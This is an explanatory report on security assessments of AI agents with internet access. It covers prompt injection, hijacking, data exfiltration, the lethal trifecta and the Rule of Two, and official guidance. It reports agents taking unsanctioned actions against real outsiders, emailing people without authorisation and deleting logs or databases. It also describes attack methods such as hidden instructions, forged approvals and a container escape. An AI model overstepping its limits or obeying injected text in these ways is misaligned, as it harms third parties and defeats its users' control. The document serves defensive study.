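# Security experts' assessments of AI agents with unrestricted internet access

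## What internet access and safeguards mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps, without a person approving each step. A tool is any software the agent can call, such as a browser, command line, mailbox or payment service. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). Products called agents range from chat assistants that can run code to systems in which several agents divide long jobs among themselves.

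Many of these products have some form of internet access. Security specialists worry most about agents with unrestricted access and weak or disabled safeguards. "Internet access" can mean several quite different powers, and "safeguards" can mean any of half a dozen mechanisms that different people control.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on. An agent that books travel uses the same cycle. Suppose a user asks one to find and book a return flight to Lisbon in the second week of May for under £200.

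1. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a flight search.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which requests another tool call, perhaps to open an airline's page. The text of that page goes into the prompt as well.
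5. The cycle repeats, through the passenger form and the payment, until the model produces a message for the user ("Your flight is booked") and no further tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each call makes the prompt longer, and when the prompt nears the most text the model can handle at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version and continues.

In this loop, the model only produces text, and the harness does the clicking, sending and paying, so a check in or around the harness can stop an action regardless of the model's output. Everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as its instructions. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role that indicates how much weight it should have, and the model is trained to follow this ranking but can fail to. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology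 (NIST), traces a class of attacks to this mixing of trusted instructions with outside data.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. For example, a hotel's page could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the traveller's passport scan to a stranger.

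Agent hijacking occurs when a successful injection makes the agent carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or in addition to it. In the hotel case, the agent might make the booking and also send off the scan, and the user might notice only the booking.

NIST calls hijacking a type of indirect prompt injection, while its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* treats the two terms as synonyms. Using one term for the attempt and another for the outcome is clearer, since many attempts fail.

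### Four kinds of internet access

The narrowest kind of access is reading pages, and even that can be limited further. By default, Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this reduces the agent's exposure to injected instructions but does not make the results trustworthy.

An agent with internet access can also send requests and data, such as search terms, form entries, emails and uploads. Even reading a page can send data out, because the agent must transmit the page's address, and an address can contain data. The Frontier Model Forum describes an attack in which an adversary gets an agent to visit a specially built address with private information in its final part. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only the request types meant for fetching (GET, HEAD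 and OPTIONS) and blocks the ones meant for uploading. This setting blocks the most obvious way to send data out, but an agent can still send data in the addresses it fetches.

An agent may also download code and run it. The travel agent might install a small program from a public repository to read a railway timetable. That program runs with whatever access the agent's machine allows, including its own network connections. OpenAI lists malware and vulnerable code among the risks of enabling internet access.

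Finally, an agent can act through the user's accounts. Once it has logged in to an airline, a mailbox or a bank, the service will usually treat its actions as the user's. Some developers therefore offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can browse without the user's credentials.

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), which grew out of a workshop with about 140 experts, similarly classifies agent tools by whether they can only read, can make limited changes or can make changes freely, and by whether they work in a trusted setting or an untrusted one such as the open internet. A research assistant that reads the web is read-only in an untrusted setting. An agent that uses a browser can make limited changes there, and an agent that operates a whole computer can make changes freely. The travel agent is in the same category as the browser agent unless someone gives it a command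 line.

Strictly speaking, unrestricted internet access means only that an agent may read from and send to any address. How much damage the agent could do depends on which other powers it is given with that access.

### The layers of safeguard, and who can weaken them

Safeguards are any measures meant to limit an agent. Four parties can loosen them: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who uses it in a product or organisation, the tester who examines it, and the user. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes probabilistic controls, which work most of the time, from deterministic ones, which apply a fixed rule whatever the model produces. A model's training and the filters around it are probabilistic. Limits on networks and permissions are mostly deterministic, though people can misconfigure them.

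Trained refusals are part of the model itself. OpenAI's *Codex system card* reports that codex-1, an early model behind the product, refused 97 per cent of requests in a synthetic malware test and 98 per cent in a set written by the company's policy experts. These results are weak evidence that a model will resist hijacking, because a hijacker may request an ordinary email task, such as forwarding a passport scan, which looks nothing like malware. To counter injections, some developers train models to give their standing instructions priority over text from a web page. Only the developer can retrain a model, unless it has published the model's weights, and it has a reason to limit refusals, because a model that declines legitimate work is less useful.

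Classifiers are filters, separate from the model, that inspect its inputs or outputs. Some look for injected instructions. Others, called cyber classifiers, block requests or outputs that look like hacking, and the developer normally runs these. A tester may want them off because a test with them on measures the model and the filter together, which can hide what the model is able to do. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran an OpenAI model on the live internet with its cyber classifiers disabled.

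Network limits depend partly on sandboxes, which come from ordinary computer security. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* defines a sandbox as a tightly controlled environment in which an untrusted program has only essential permissions. The program usually can't access the file system or the network.

Egress control means limiting the traffic that leaves a machine or a private network. MITRE's *Outbound Traffic Filtering* describes this as commonly done with firewall rules. For agents, this often means an allowlist, which contains the only addresses the agent may contact.

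Customers can easily loosen these limits in Codex. The cloud version of the agent has no internet access by default while it works, but a customer can allow access to a chosen list of domains, to a preset list of sites that programmers commonly need, or to everything, under a setting that OpenAI labels "All (unrestricted)". The company concedes that finding the right domains can take trial and error, which could easily lead an impatient customer to choose unrestricted access.

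OpenAI gives the example of a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with a hidden script that sends part of the user's work to an outside server. If an agent with unrestricted access ran the script, the data would reach that server. The preset list of allowed sites would block the transfer because it doesn't include the server, though the agent could still read the hostile report because GitHub is on the list.

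A sandbox may also cover less than its owner assumes. The Codex sandbox applies to the tool that runs commands, and according to Bolin, tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools the agent can use. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires, and NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* applies it to both people and processes acting for them. Under this rule, an AI agent booking travel could read the user's calendar for the second week of May but could not open the rest of the mailbox.

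Deployers often grant more than that. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other agencies co-wrote, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who takes over one minor tool then gains all of the agent's access, a version of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. The company's motive will be familiar to office network administrators. However, granting a permission for one task and revoking it afterwards is awkward for an agent that updates a calendar every morning.

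Monitoring rarely prevents the first bad action, but it gives someone the chance to notice it and stop the next. Developers watch for abuse across their customers, and OpenAI built two monitors for the launch of Codex. Deployers keep logs of their own agents. These logs are long and repetitive, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, and agents can work faster than people can follow. Deployers also have cost and privacy reasons to record less.

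Human approval is the safeguard that users notice and have most reason to resent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that agents ask for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as paying for a flight. It also warns that people who get too many requests may approve them without checking, leaving only the appearance of oversight. Codex lets users turn the requests off or have a second AI agent review them against a written policy. The second agent reviews only actions that already required approval, so anything the sandbox allows goes ahead without review.

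Users can also remove several layers in one step. Codex has a command-line option, nicknamed "yolo", that turns off both the sandbox and the approval requests. Web search then switches by default from OpenAI's index to live pages, according to OpenAI, which does not recommend the option. The model's trained refusals remain in place.

A government tester's setup can be nearly the reverse, with classifiers turned off but machines isolated and staff reading the logs. Both agents have "weakened safeguards" but are exposed to different failures, so evidence about one only partly applies to the other.

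### The bodies that assess the risk

Most of the assessments come from a small group of organisations, which do different kinds of work.

- NIST writes technical standards and guidelines for the United States, most of which private companies may adopt or ignore.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, tests AI models and leads its work on standards for agents.
- CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises public bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure on defending their systems.
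- The national cyber security centres of the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand give similar advice in their own countries, and often publish jointly with CISA and the US National Security Agency.
- OWASP, originally the Open Web Application Security Project, is a community of practitioners that publishes ranked lists of common risks, including one for agents.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests on advanced models, sometimes together with CAISI.
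- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that publishes advice on safety practices. Its members develop the models in question, which gives them inside knowledge and also a commercial interest in how strict the advice is.

Of these, only NIST has writing standards as a central task, and its standards for agents are at an early stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promised research and guidelines in the months ahead and left industry to lead the technical standards. Older security frameworks still apply to the machines and networks that agents run on. The best known, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, dates from 2014, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that it was not designed for the capabilities of current agents.

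The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents are risky partly because the relevant standards are immature. Their own document includes a disclaimer that it is general advice. Laws on data protection, computer misuse and negligence may still apply once something goes wrong. But most of what has been written specifically for agents is guidance, so a company that gives an agent unrestricted internet access will usually be ignoring a recommendation rather than breaking a binding standard.

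## How internet access changes the threat model

A threat model describes what needs protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and which parts of the system its designers assume they can trust. For conventional software, engineers rely on a few assumptions about how programs behave. Some of these assumptions fail for a language model even on a computer with no network connection. Open internet access breaks others and lets strangers exploit the failures.

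### What engineers assume about conventional software

Suppose an accountancy practice has a program that emails clients whose tax returns are nearly due. It looks up the deadlines in a database, fills in a template and sends the message.

A conventional program that generates letters keeps its code separate from its data. If a client registers a company as "Delete All Records Ltd", the program prints that name at the top of the letter and deletes nothing. An AI agent doing the same job lacks this separation because its instructions and the emails it reads are in the same prompt.

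A conventional program's code also fixes its behaviour, so a reviewer can read it and work out nearly everything the program will do. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes agents as stochastic and sensitive to context. The same request can lead to different actions on different days, and a small change in what the agent reads can alter its plan. A hundred successful tests are therefore weaker evidence about an agent's next run than about a conventional program's. A reviewer can still work out some limits on an agent, because the harness around the model is ordinary code. An agent whose only tools are a calendar and a calculator can do only what those tools permit. But a browser or a command line permits so many actions that a reviewer who knows the agent is limited to one still knows very little about what it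 will do.

The reminder program receives its inputs by one known route, where the practice can put a check. An agent with a browser chooses its sources as it works, and may choose a page that nobody at the practice has heard of. Deng and colleagues treat every interface where an agent receives or emits information as a trust boundary that an attacker could exploit, and they describe the web as untrusted and adversarial by default. Attacks can also enter through tool results and through memory, since notes that an agent saved from a hostile page in March may still influence its work in May. Security engineers call the full set of these entry and exit points the attack surface, and an owner cannot list them all if the agent may read any address.

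The last assumption is that permissions match a function. The reminder program only needs to read deadlines and send one kind of email, and the practice can give it an account that allows exactly that. The partners may give an agent different work each week, so its account has to allow for many jobs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential might let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Organisations have governed automated logins for years, according to Information Age's *AI agents don’t need to break in*, an opinion article for Australian company boards, but those logins follow a script. The article says that an agent has no such script and inherits every permission on its account, including the ones "nobody remembers granting".

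Internet access creates only part of this risk. An offline agent that summarises the practice's own files already mixes instructions with data and behaves unpredictably, but the worst result is usually a poor summary. Strangers can write some of the text that steers the agent once it has unrestricted access to read online, and unrestricted sending access lets the consequences reach people outside the practice.

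### Three routes to harm

With internet access, an agent can take in hostile content, leak private data, or act against outsiders even when nobody has attacked it. A defence against one of these risks may not protect against the others.

An attacker can get hostile content to the practice's agent just by sending an email, or by publishing a page that the agent will probably find when it looks up a tax rule. Injected text could do damage even if no data leaves the practice, for example by making the agent delete a client's correspondence. Deng and colleagues also warn that a single injection can spread through a whole chain of tasks if one agent summarises a hostile page and other agents work from the summary.

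An agent can leak private data through any tool that contacts an outside server. Willison (2025), a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that loading an image or showing the user a link to click can be enough. He lists 14 products in which he had seen such leaks between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out, which protects the data but doesn't make the model harder to fool. An agent can also leak data with no attacker involved. If it gets stuck on an unusual tax question, it might paste the client's name and figures into a public forum to ask for help.

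The least familiar route to harm involves no attacker. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, even though nobody had injected instructions telling it to.

Conventional software can also harm outsiders. A badly written reminder program might email the same client 4,000 times or overload a website with requests. These faults repeat an action that a programmer wrote, so somebody can find the line of code and correct it. An agent can put together a series of steps that nobody wrote, perhaps including guessing a password, because they serve its task. The closest comparison is an overzealous employee, but an employee who breaks into a supplier's computer knows they could be fired or prosecuted.

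Most threat models also fit this situation poorly, because they list an organisation's own assets and the outsiders who might attack them. Here the outsiders need protection from the organisation's agent, and they have had no say in its safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) seems to have had this in mind in its interim advice of August 2026. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the agency told organisations to make it easy for third parties to identify where an agent's activity comes from, and to be able to halt the agent immediately.

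Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, reviewed the public accounts of three sets of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed between 21 July and 4 August 2026. None occurred in ordinary commercial deployment. All came from evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. The agents were doing cyber security work, so they started much closer to that kind of behaviour than an accountant's agent would.

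There is some evidence of a milder version of this in office work. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested models on 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an outsider's email and asks for an internal job, which the user has authorised, and a reply to the outsider, which the user has not. None of the messages contained an attack. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user stated that outside messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 per cent and the other two fell to zero. The scenarios were artificial, and an unapproved email is much less serious than an intrusion. But the results suggest that some overreach happens because users do not state the limits, which is easy to fix.

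### Why prompt injection lacks a fix like the one for SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a box on a form, such as the one for a surname. A poorly written program pastes the text into its query, and the database runs the fragment as a command.

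Web developers know this problem well and solve it with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called it dangerous to compare the two. Many security professionals assume that they are the same sort of problem and will have the same sort of fix. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model processes all text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and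 it has no separate input for data such as the CV.

Developers have tried to make models separate instructions from data by using training, filters and tags that mark the data. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. They can make attacks harder, but he thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

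David C proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. In the classic version, someone tricks a program that has higher privileges than they do into using those privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix this by making the program check whose request it is serving. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the check would depend on the model correctly interpreting text that the attacker may have written.

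Without a built-in boundary, there is no guarantee that attacks will fail, but how often they succeed is a separate question. A model could in principle still learn to rank its instructions very reliably. That reliability has to be judged against an attacker who can keep trying. Some vendors claim that their filters catch 95 per cent of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and a chance above 99 per cent in 100 attempts. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

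David C treats the risk as permanent, so he advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text to the model has direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the job may not suit a language model. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

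This rule is severe when applied to the open web. Anyone can publish a page, so an agent that has just read an arbitrary one should have only the privileges of an anonymous stranger. The accountancy practice would not let a stranger open its payroll files, so under the rule it could not let the agent both browse freely and open those files, at least within the same task.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

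Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test for people who connect agents to tools but don't design the software. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can then place an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, describes prompt injection under these conditions as an authorisation bypass, because the attacker obtains access that nobody granted.

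People can assemble the combination by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes one tool is enough. Willison cites a GitHub connector that could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also publish proposed changes, and the private code could leak through them.

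Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, normally with a person approving its actions. "Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the inclusion of state changes, since his own test covers only theft. He preferred such design rules to filters partly because a team of 14 researchers, some from leading AI companies, had just bypassed 12 published defences.

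He then objected to Meta's diagram, which marked any pair of properties as safe. In a note added to *New prompt injection papers*, he wrote that an agent with untrusted inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Meta accepted the point and revised the diagram.

### Removing one element at a time

Suppose an accountancy practice gives an agent access to its mailbox and a browser, and lets it send emails and submit web forms. A stranger posing as a new client sends an email containing hidden instructions to find the latest payroll file and send it to an outside address, and the agent has the access it needs to do both.

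Removing one element of the trifecta is harder than removing one tool because the tools' roles overlap. The mailbox contains both private data and messages from strangers, while the browser loads untrusted pages and can also send data out.

The practice could start by cutting off the agent's access to private data, including the payroll file, by disconnecting the mailbox and running the browser in a sandbox with no saved logins. Meta describes a similar setup, in which an email agent is confined to a test environment, and concludes that an injection would have no meaningful impact. That would be too optimistic on the open internet, where a hostile page could still get the agent to post spam, submit fraudulent forms or probe somebody else's server, all from the practice's network address. The practice would then have to explain itself to the outsiders who were harmed.

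Alternatively, the practice could remove the untrusted content by blocking the open web and letting the agent read only mail from known clients. This stops the stranger's email, but not a hostile message that comes from a client's hacked account or that a client forwards in good faith. It also doesn't prevent the agent's own mistakes, such as sending one client's tax return to another with a similar name. And the practice would lose most of the benefits it wanted from internet access.

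The remaining option is to restrict the agent's outside communication. Blocking outgoing email is not enough, because the agent could still leak payroll data by including it in a web address it visits. For a travel assistant with this configuration, Meta suggests requiring a person to confirm every action and limiting the browser to addresses from trusted sources, so the agent cannot visit an address it has constructed.

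Injected text can still do damage inside the practice. It could make the agent replace the bank details on a draft invoice, so that an accountant sends it out and the client pays the thief. No private data has left, so a practice using the trifecta as a checklist would have approved this design. The Rule of Two covers this case because editing the invoice changes state and would need approval, but Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly. An agent that changes nothing can also repeat a false statement from a hostile email in its summary, which Meta classes as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not address.

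The trifecta does not cover unsanctioned action. An agent with no private data and no hostile input can still act against outsiders if it can send requests. Only restricting outgoing communication helps with this problem, and that restriction also interferes with the most tasks. Meta says that following its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges.

In some designs, an agent's access changes partway through a task. Meta suggests that an agent could start with web access and no private data, then switch permanently to private data with communication disabled. For example, an agent doing tax work could look up a rule online, lose its connection, and only then open the client's file. Anything hostile it read online would still be in its prompt, so a person should still check what it writes in the file.

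### The argument that agents may always fall for it

Both rules are based on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, for different reasons than David C, that no future defence could stop them all. They reject the idea that prompt injection is mainly a matter of instructions hidden in data.

Some security experts start from the premise that a useful agent has to act on claims in outside content. For example, someone requesting a travel refund by email might write that the head of department has approved it. This claim contains no instruction to the model, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would be secure, but it would also refuse legitimate refunds.

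Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take a second premise from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. They extend the theory from information to actions. On this view, an attacker can succeed by falsifying one of these factors, for example by forging an approval that would make the action appropriate if it were real.

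Their remaining premise is that an agent cannot verify every claim. From here the mathematics is short. Take two situations that look identical to the agent after all its checks. In one, the head of department approved the refund. In the other, a thief invented the approval. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. It pays the thief with probability *p* and refuses the genuine claimant with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1:

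*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If an agent can't tell thieves from honest claimants and pays 30 per cent of their requests, it will pay 30 per cent of the thieves and turn away 70 per cent of the honest claimants. Whatever share it pays, the two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. The paper concludes that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little.

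The proof is sound, but it holds only if such a pair of situations exists, and this condition is the weakest part of the argument. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not shown that every deployment contains such a pair, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but the theorem does not prove this.

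Their own experiment shows how much depends on whether an agent can check what it is told. An attacking model, which could see the email assistant's instructions and revise its own messages, got an unauthorised email sent in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it. The assistant had no way to verify the quotation, but an agent with access to the user's sent mail could search for the original. If an approval was given over the phone, there is no message to find, so the agent can ask the user, which resolves the ambiguity but makes the agent somewhat less autonomous.

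The argument adds something to David C's, because a model with a perfect boundary between instructions and data would still face the forged approval, which is only data. The paper tested two of Meta's injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a false claim that the user had authorised the assistant to act. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test was hard because the detectors received only the email and not the user's instructions, but a filter that scans incoming content normally has the same limitation.

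The proof applies beyond language models. A human bookkeeper who received the same email and could not check it would face the same odds.

### New risks or inherited ones

The bookkeeper example supports the view that the novelty of agents is overstated. *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026), an opinion column, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. If a trainee's login at the accountancy practice opens the payroll files, that was already a problem before the practice had an agent. The agent makes it more urgent because it can do more damage in a working day than a person with the same access.

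Responding to the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that established security fundamentals remain essential and that detecting an incident after the fact would not be enough. In IT Brew's *How IT pros should think of AI security risk*, Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects to calling a model "rogue" when it was given a vague task or lacked a safeguard, even if nobody could predict its exact steps. Ram Bala, a professor at Santa Clara University, argues in the same article that agents are very different computing systems and that security teams need to think about them very differently.

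Cosgrove's position holds up well for private data going out. The permissions that expose payroll files to an agent also expose them to staff and malware, and limits on outgoing traffic work against all three. Vendors stopped most of the leaks on Willison's list by blocking a route the data could leave by, which is ordinary security work.

Fraudsters have always deceived trusted intermediaries, so the harm from hostile content reaching an agent is old, but the remedy has changed. An organisation that treats prompt injection like SQL injection will wait for a patch that may never come. The scale also differs. A fraudster has to fool bookkeepers one at a time, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that emails written to fool one model often fooled models from other companies.

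The position is weakest on unsanctioned action against third parties. Inherited access cannot explain such action, because the people and organisations affected in the UK test had not granted the agents any access. Ibrahim may well be right that responsibility lies with whoever set the task and removed the safeguards. But the practice still needs a threat model that includes its own agent as a possible attacker, which its reminder program never required. An allowlist, though an old control, is still the most direct one, because it leaves an agent far fewer outsiders to harm.

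## What published security guidance says

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Security practitioners, Singapore's government technology agency and the AI industry have also issued guidance. All of this guidance relies on specialists' judgement about what could go wrong, and some of it also draws on real incidents.

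### The advice from the Five Eyes agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This advice covers every kind of access, including internet access. An agent that reads public web pages and writes a summary could meet both conditions, but an accountancy practice's agent that opens client files could not. The agencies add that some repetitive work doesn't need an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

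The agencies name web search as a route for indirect prompt injection, so even an agent that can only read is exposed. They also include "network egress", meaning outgoing traffic, in a short list of actions that a person should review or approve because mistakes can have serious consequences. Taken literally, this would require a person to review or approve every web search, since a search sends words to an outside server. The agencies probably mean traffic to new or unusual destinations, but they don't define the term.

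The guidance groups the risks into five categories and gives a hypothetical example of each. The example for privilege risks is a purchasing agent that has far more access than it needs. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs without checking them. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, such as a currency converter, and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, because the agent has permission for everything it does. The audit log records each payment under the agent's trusted identity, so the payments look like routine purchases to an investigator.

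Nothing in this case requires open internet access, although open browsing would give an attacker another way to reach the agent.

Design and configuration risks come from choices people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' example, a company connects a scheduling component to its customer support agent and grants it broad access at start-up, and the system stores that approval. When an attacker later takes over the component, the agent still relies on the stored approval and uses account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Weak barriers between agents then let the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

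Behaviour risks include specification gaming, in which an agent meets its goal in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also include a case in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. That case would fit equally well under privilege, since the agent could delete the logs only because the company let it write almost anywhere in the file system.

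Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. One agent can invent an answer that the next treats as fact, and repeated hand-offs can exhaust a system's computing capacity. An attacker can also publish a harmful tool under a name close to a legitimate one, which the agencies call squatting. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an agent that can find and load new tools from the internet is a likely target.

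Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If three agents were involved in a mistaken payment and each kept only a partial log, the company may be unable to determine which one caused the mistake or who is responsible for it.

The agencies' main advice, to use agents only for low-risk tasks, seems inconsistent with the rest of their document. For example, they recommend requiring fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before each privileged action, which an agent doing only low-risk work would hardly need. They probably expect organisations to give agents riskier work over time, since they advise starting with low-risk tasks and expanding in stages, with particular caution until security practices, testing methods and standards mature.

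### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP's practitioners relied more on incidents. OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, and its resource page still shows that edition. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe the entries as a response to what had already happened to early adopters. They call all ten entries "not theoretical" but give a named incident or demonstrated attack for only six.

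*Agentic Security*, a presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), gives examples that allow a rough division of OWASP's entries by how much they depend on the internet. OWASP does not sort them this way itself.

| Entry | Example | Part played by internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send out earlier messages and attachments | Brings the instruction in and carries the data out |
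| Tool misuse and exploitation | A crafted request to clean up "old" items makes an agent delete valid records and send the data away | Needed for the theft but not for the deletion |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful GitHub credential leaks to a weaker agent, which deletes a private repository or makes it public | The agent needs one online service, not the open web |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A GitHub tool returns text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out | Increases the risk if agents load outside tools as they work |
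| Unexpected code execution | An agent reads an attacker's web page, then downloads and runs a script | Supplies both the instruction and the script |
| Memory and context poisoning | An attacker's text enters an agent's long-term memory and distorts its answers weeks later | One way in, but the harm can occur offline |
| Insecure communication between agents | A fake agent registers as a colleague and intercepts instructions | Increases the risk if agents accept partners from outside |
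| Cascading failures | A false alarm leads a chain of defence agents to shut down systems | Not needed |
| Exploitation of human trust | An assistant vouches for a fraudulent payment, and a person approves it | Not needed |
| Rogue agents | An agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a production database | Not needed |

The example of code execution depends most directly on open browsing. Positive Security, a security firm, demonstrated the attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent, which visited a page controlled by an attacker during a routine task. The page contained instructions to download and run a script in order to continue. The agent was running inside a container, a common kind of sandbox, but the attacker's commands exploited mistakes in the container's setup to reach the host machine.

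An organisation that cut its agents off from the web would still have to deal with three of the listed risks: false alarms, misplaced trust and deleted databases.

OWASP says that more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies contributed to the list over more than a year, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the number in the hundreds. The project consulted NIST, the NCSC, the UK's financial regulator, Airbus and JPMorgan, among others. A review board included specialists from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon. This breadth makes it unlikely that the list reflects one company's products or one person's views. But many of the contributors sell security for agents, and one endorsement in the press release also advertises the endorser's product. Neither announcement explains how the contributors weighed one risk against another.

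Cisco, a maker of network equipment, both praised and criticized OWASP's list in the same month. Hyrum Anderson, a Cisco director who sat on the review board, called it a "thoroughly validated foundation". The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a rival scheme, credits OWASP with turning scattered research into categories that security teams can test. It also criticizes the list as too narrow, short on detail about how attacks unfold and hard to turn into specific controls. Cisco has an interest in the comparison, but the last complaint is fair, because a category such as "agent goal hijack" names a risk without specifying which setting an engineer should change.

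### Singapore's risk scores

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) try to close that gap between risks and controls. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. Their framework starts from an agent's capabilities, the actions it can take on its own. They prefer this to examining each tool because many search tools allow the same action, while a single GitHub connector allows several. The capabilities include internet and search access, running code, operating a computer through its screen, carrying out business transactions and publishing official statements.

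Some published security guidance identifies two risks of giving AI agents internet and search access. A malicious website may inject instructions, or the agent may rely on a website that is wrong or out of date. To counter injection, the guidance recommends using filters that detect attacks, cleaning web content before it enters the prompt, and getting results from a structured search service instead of scraping pages.

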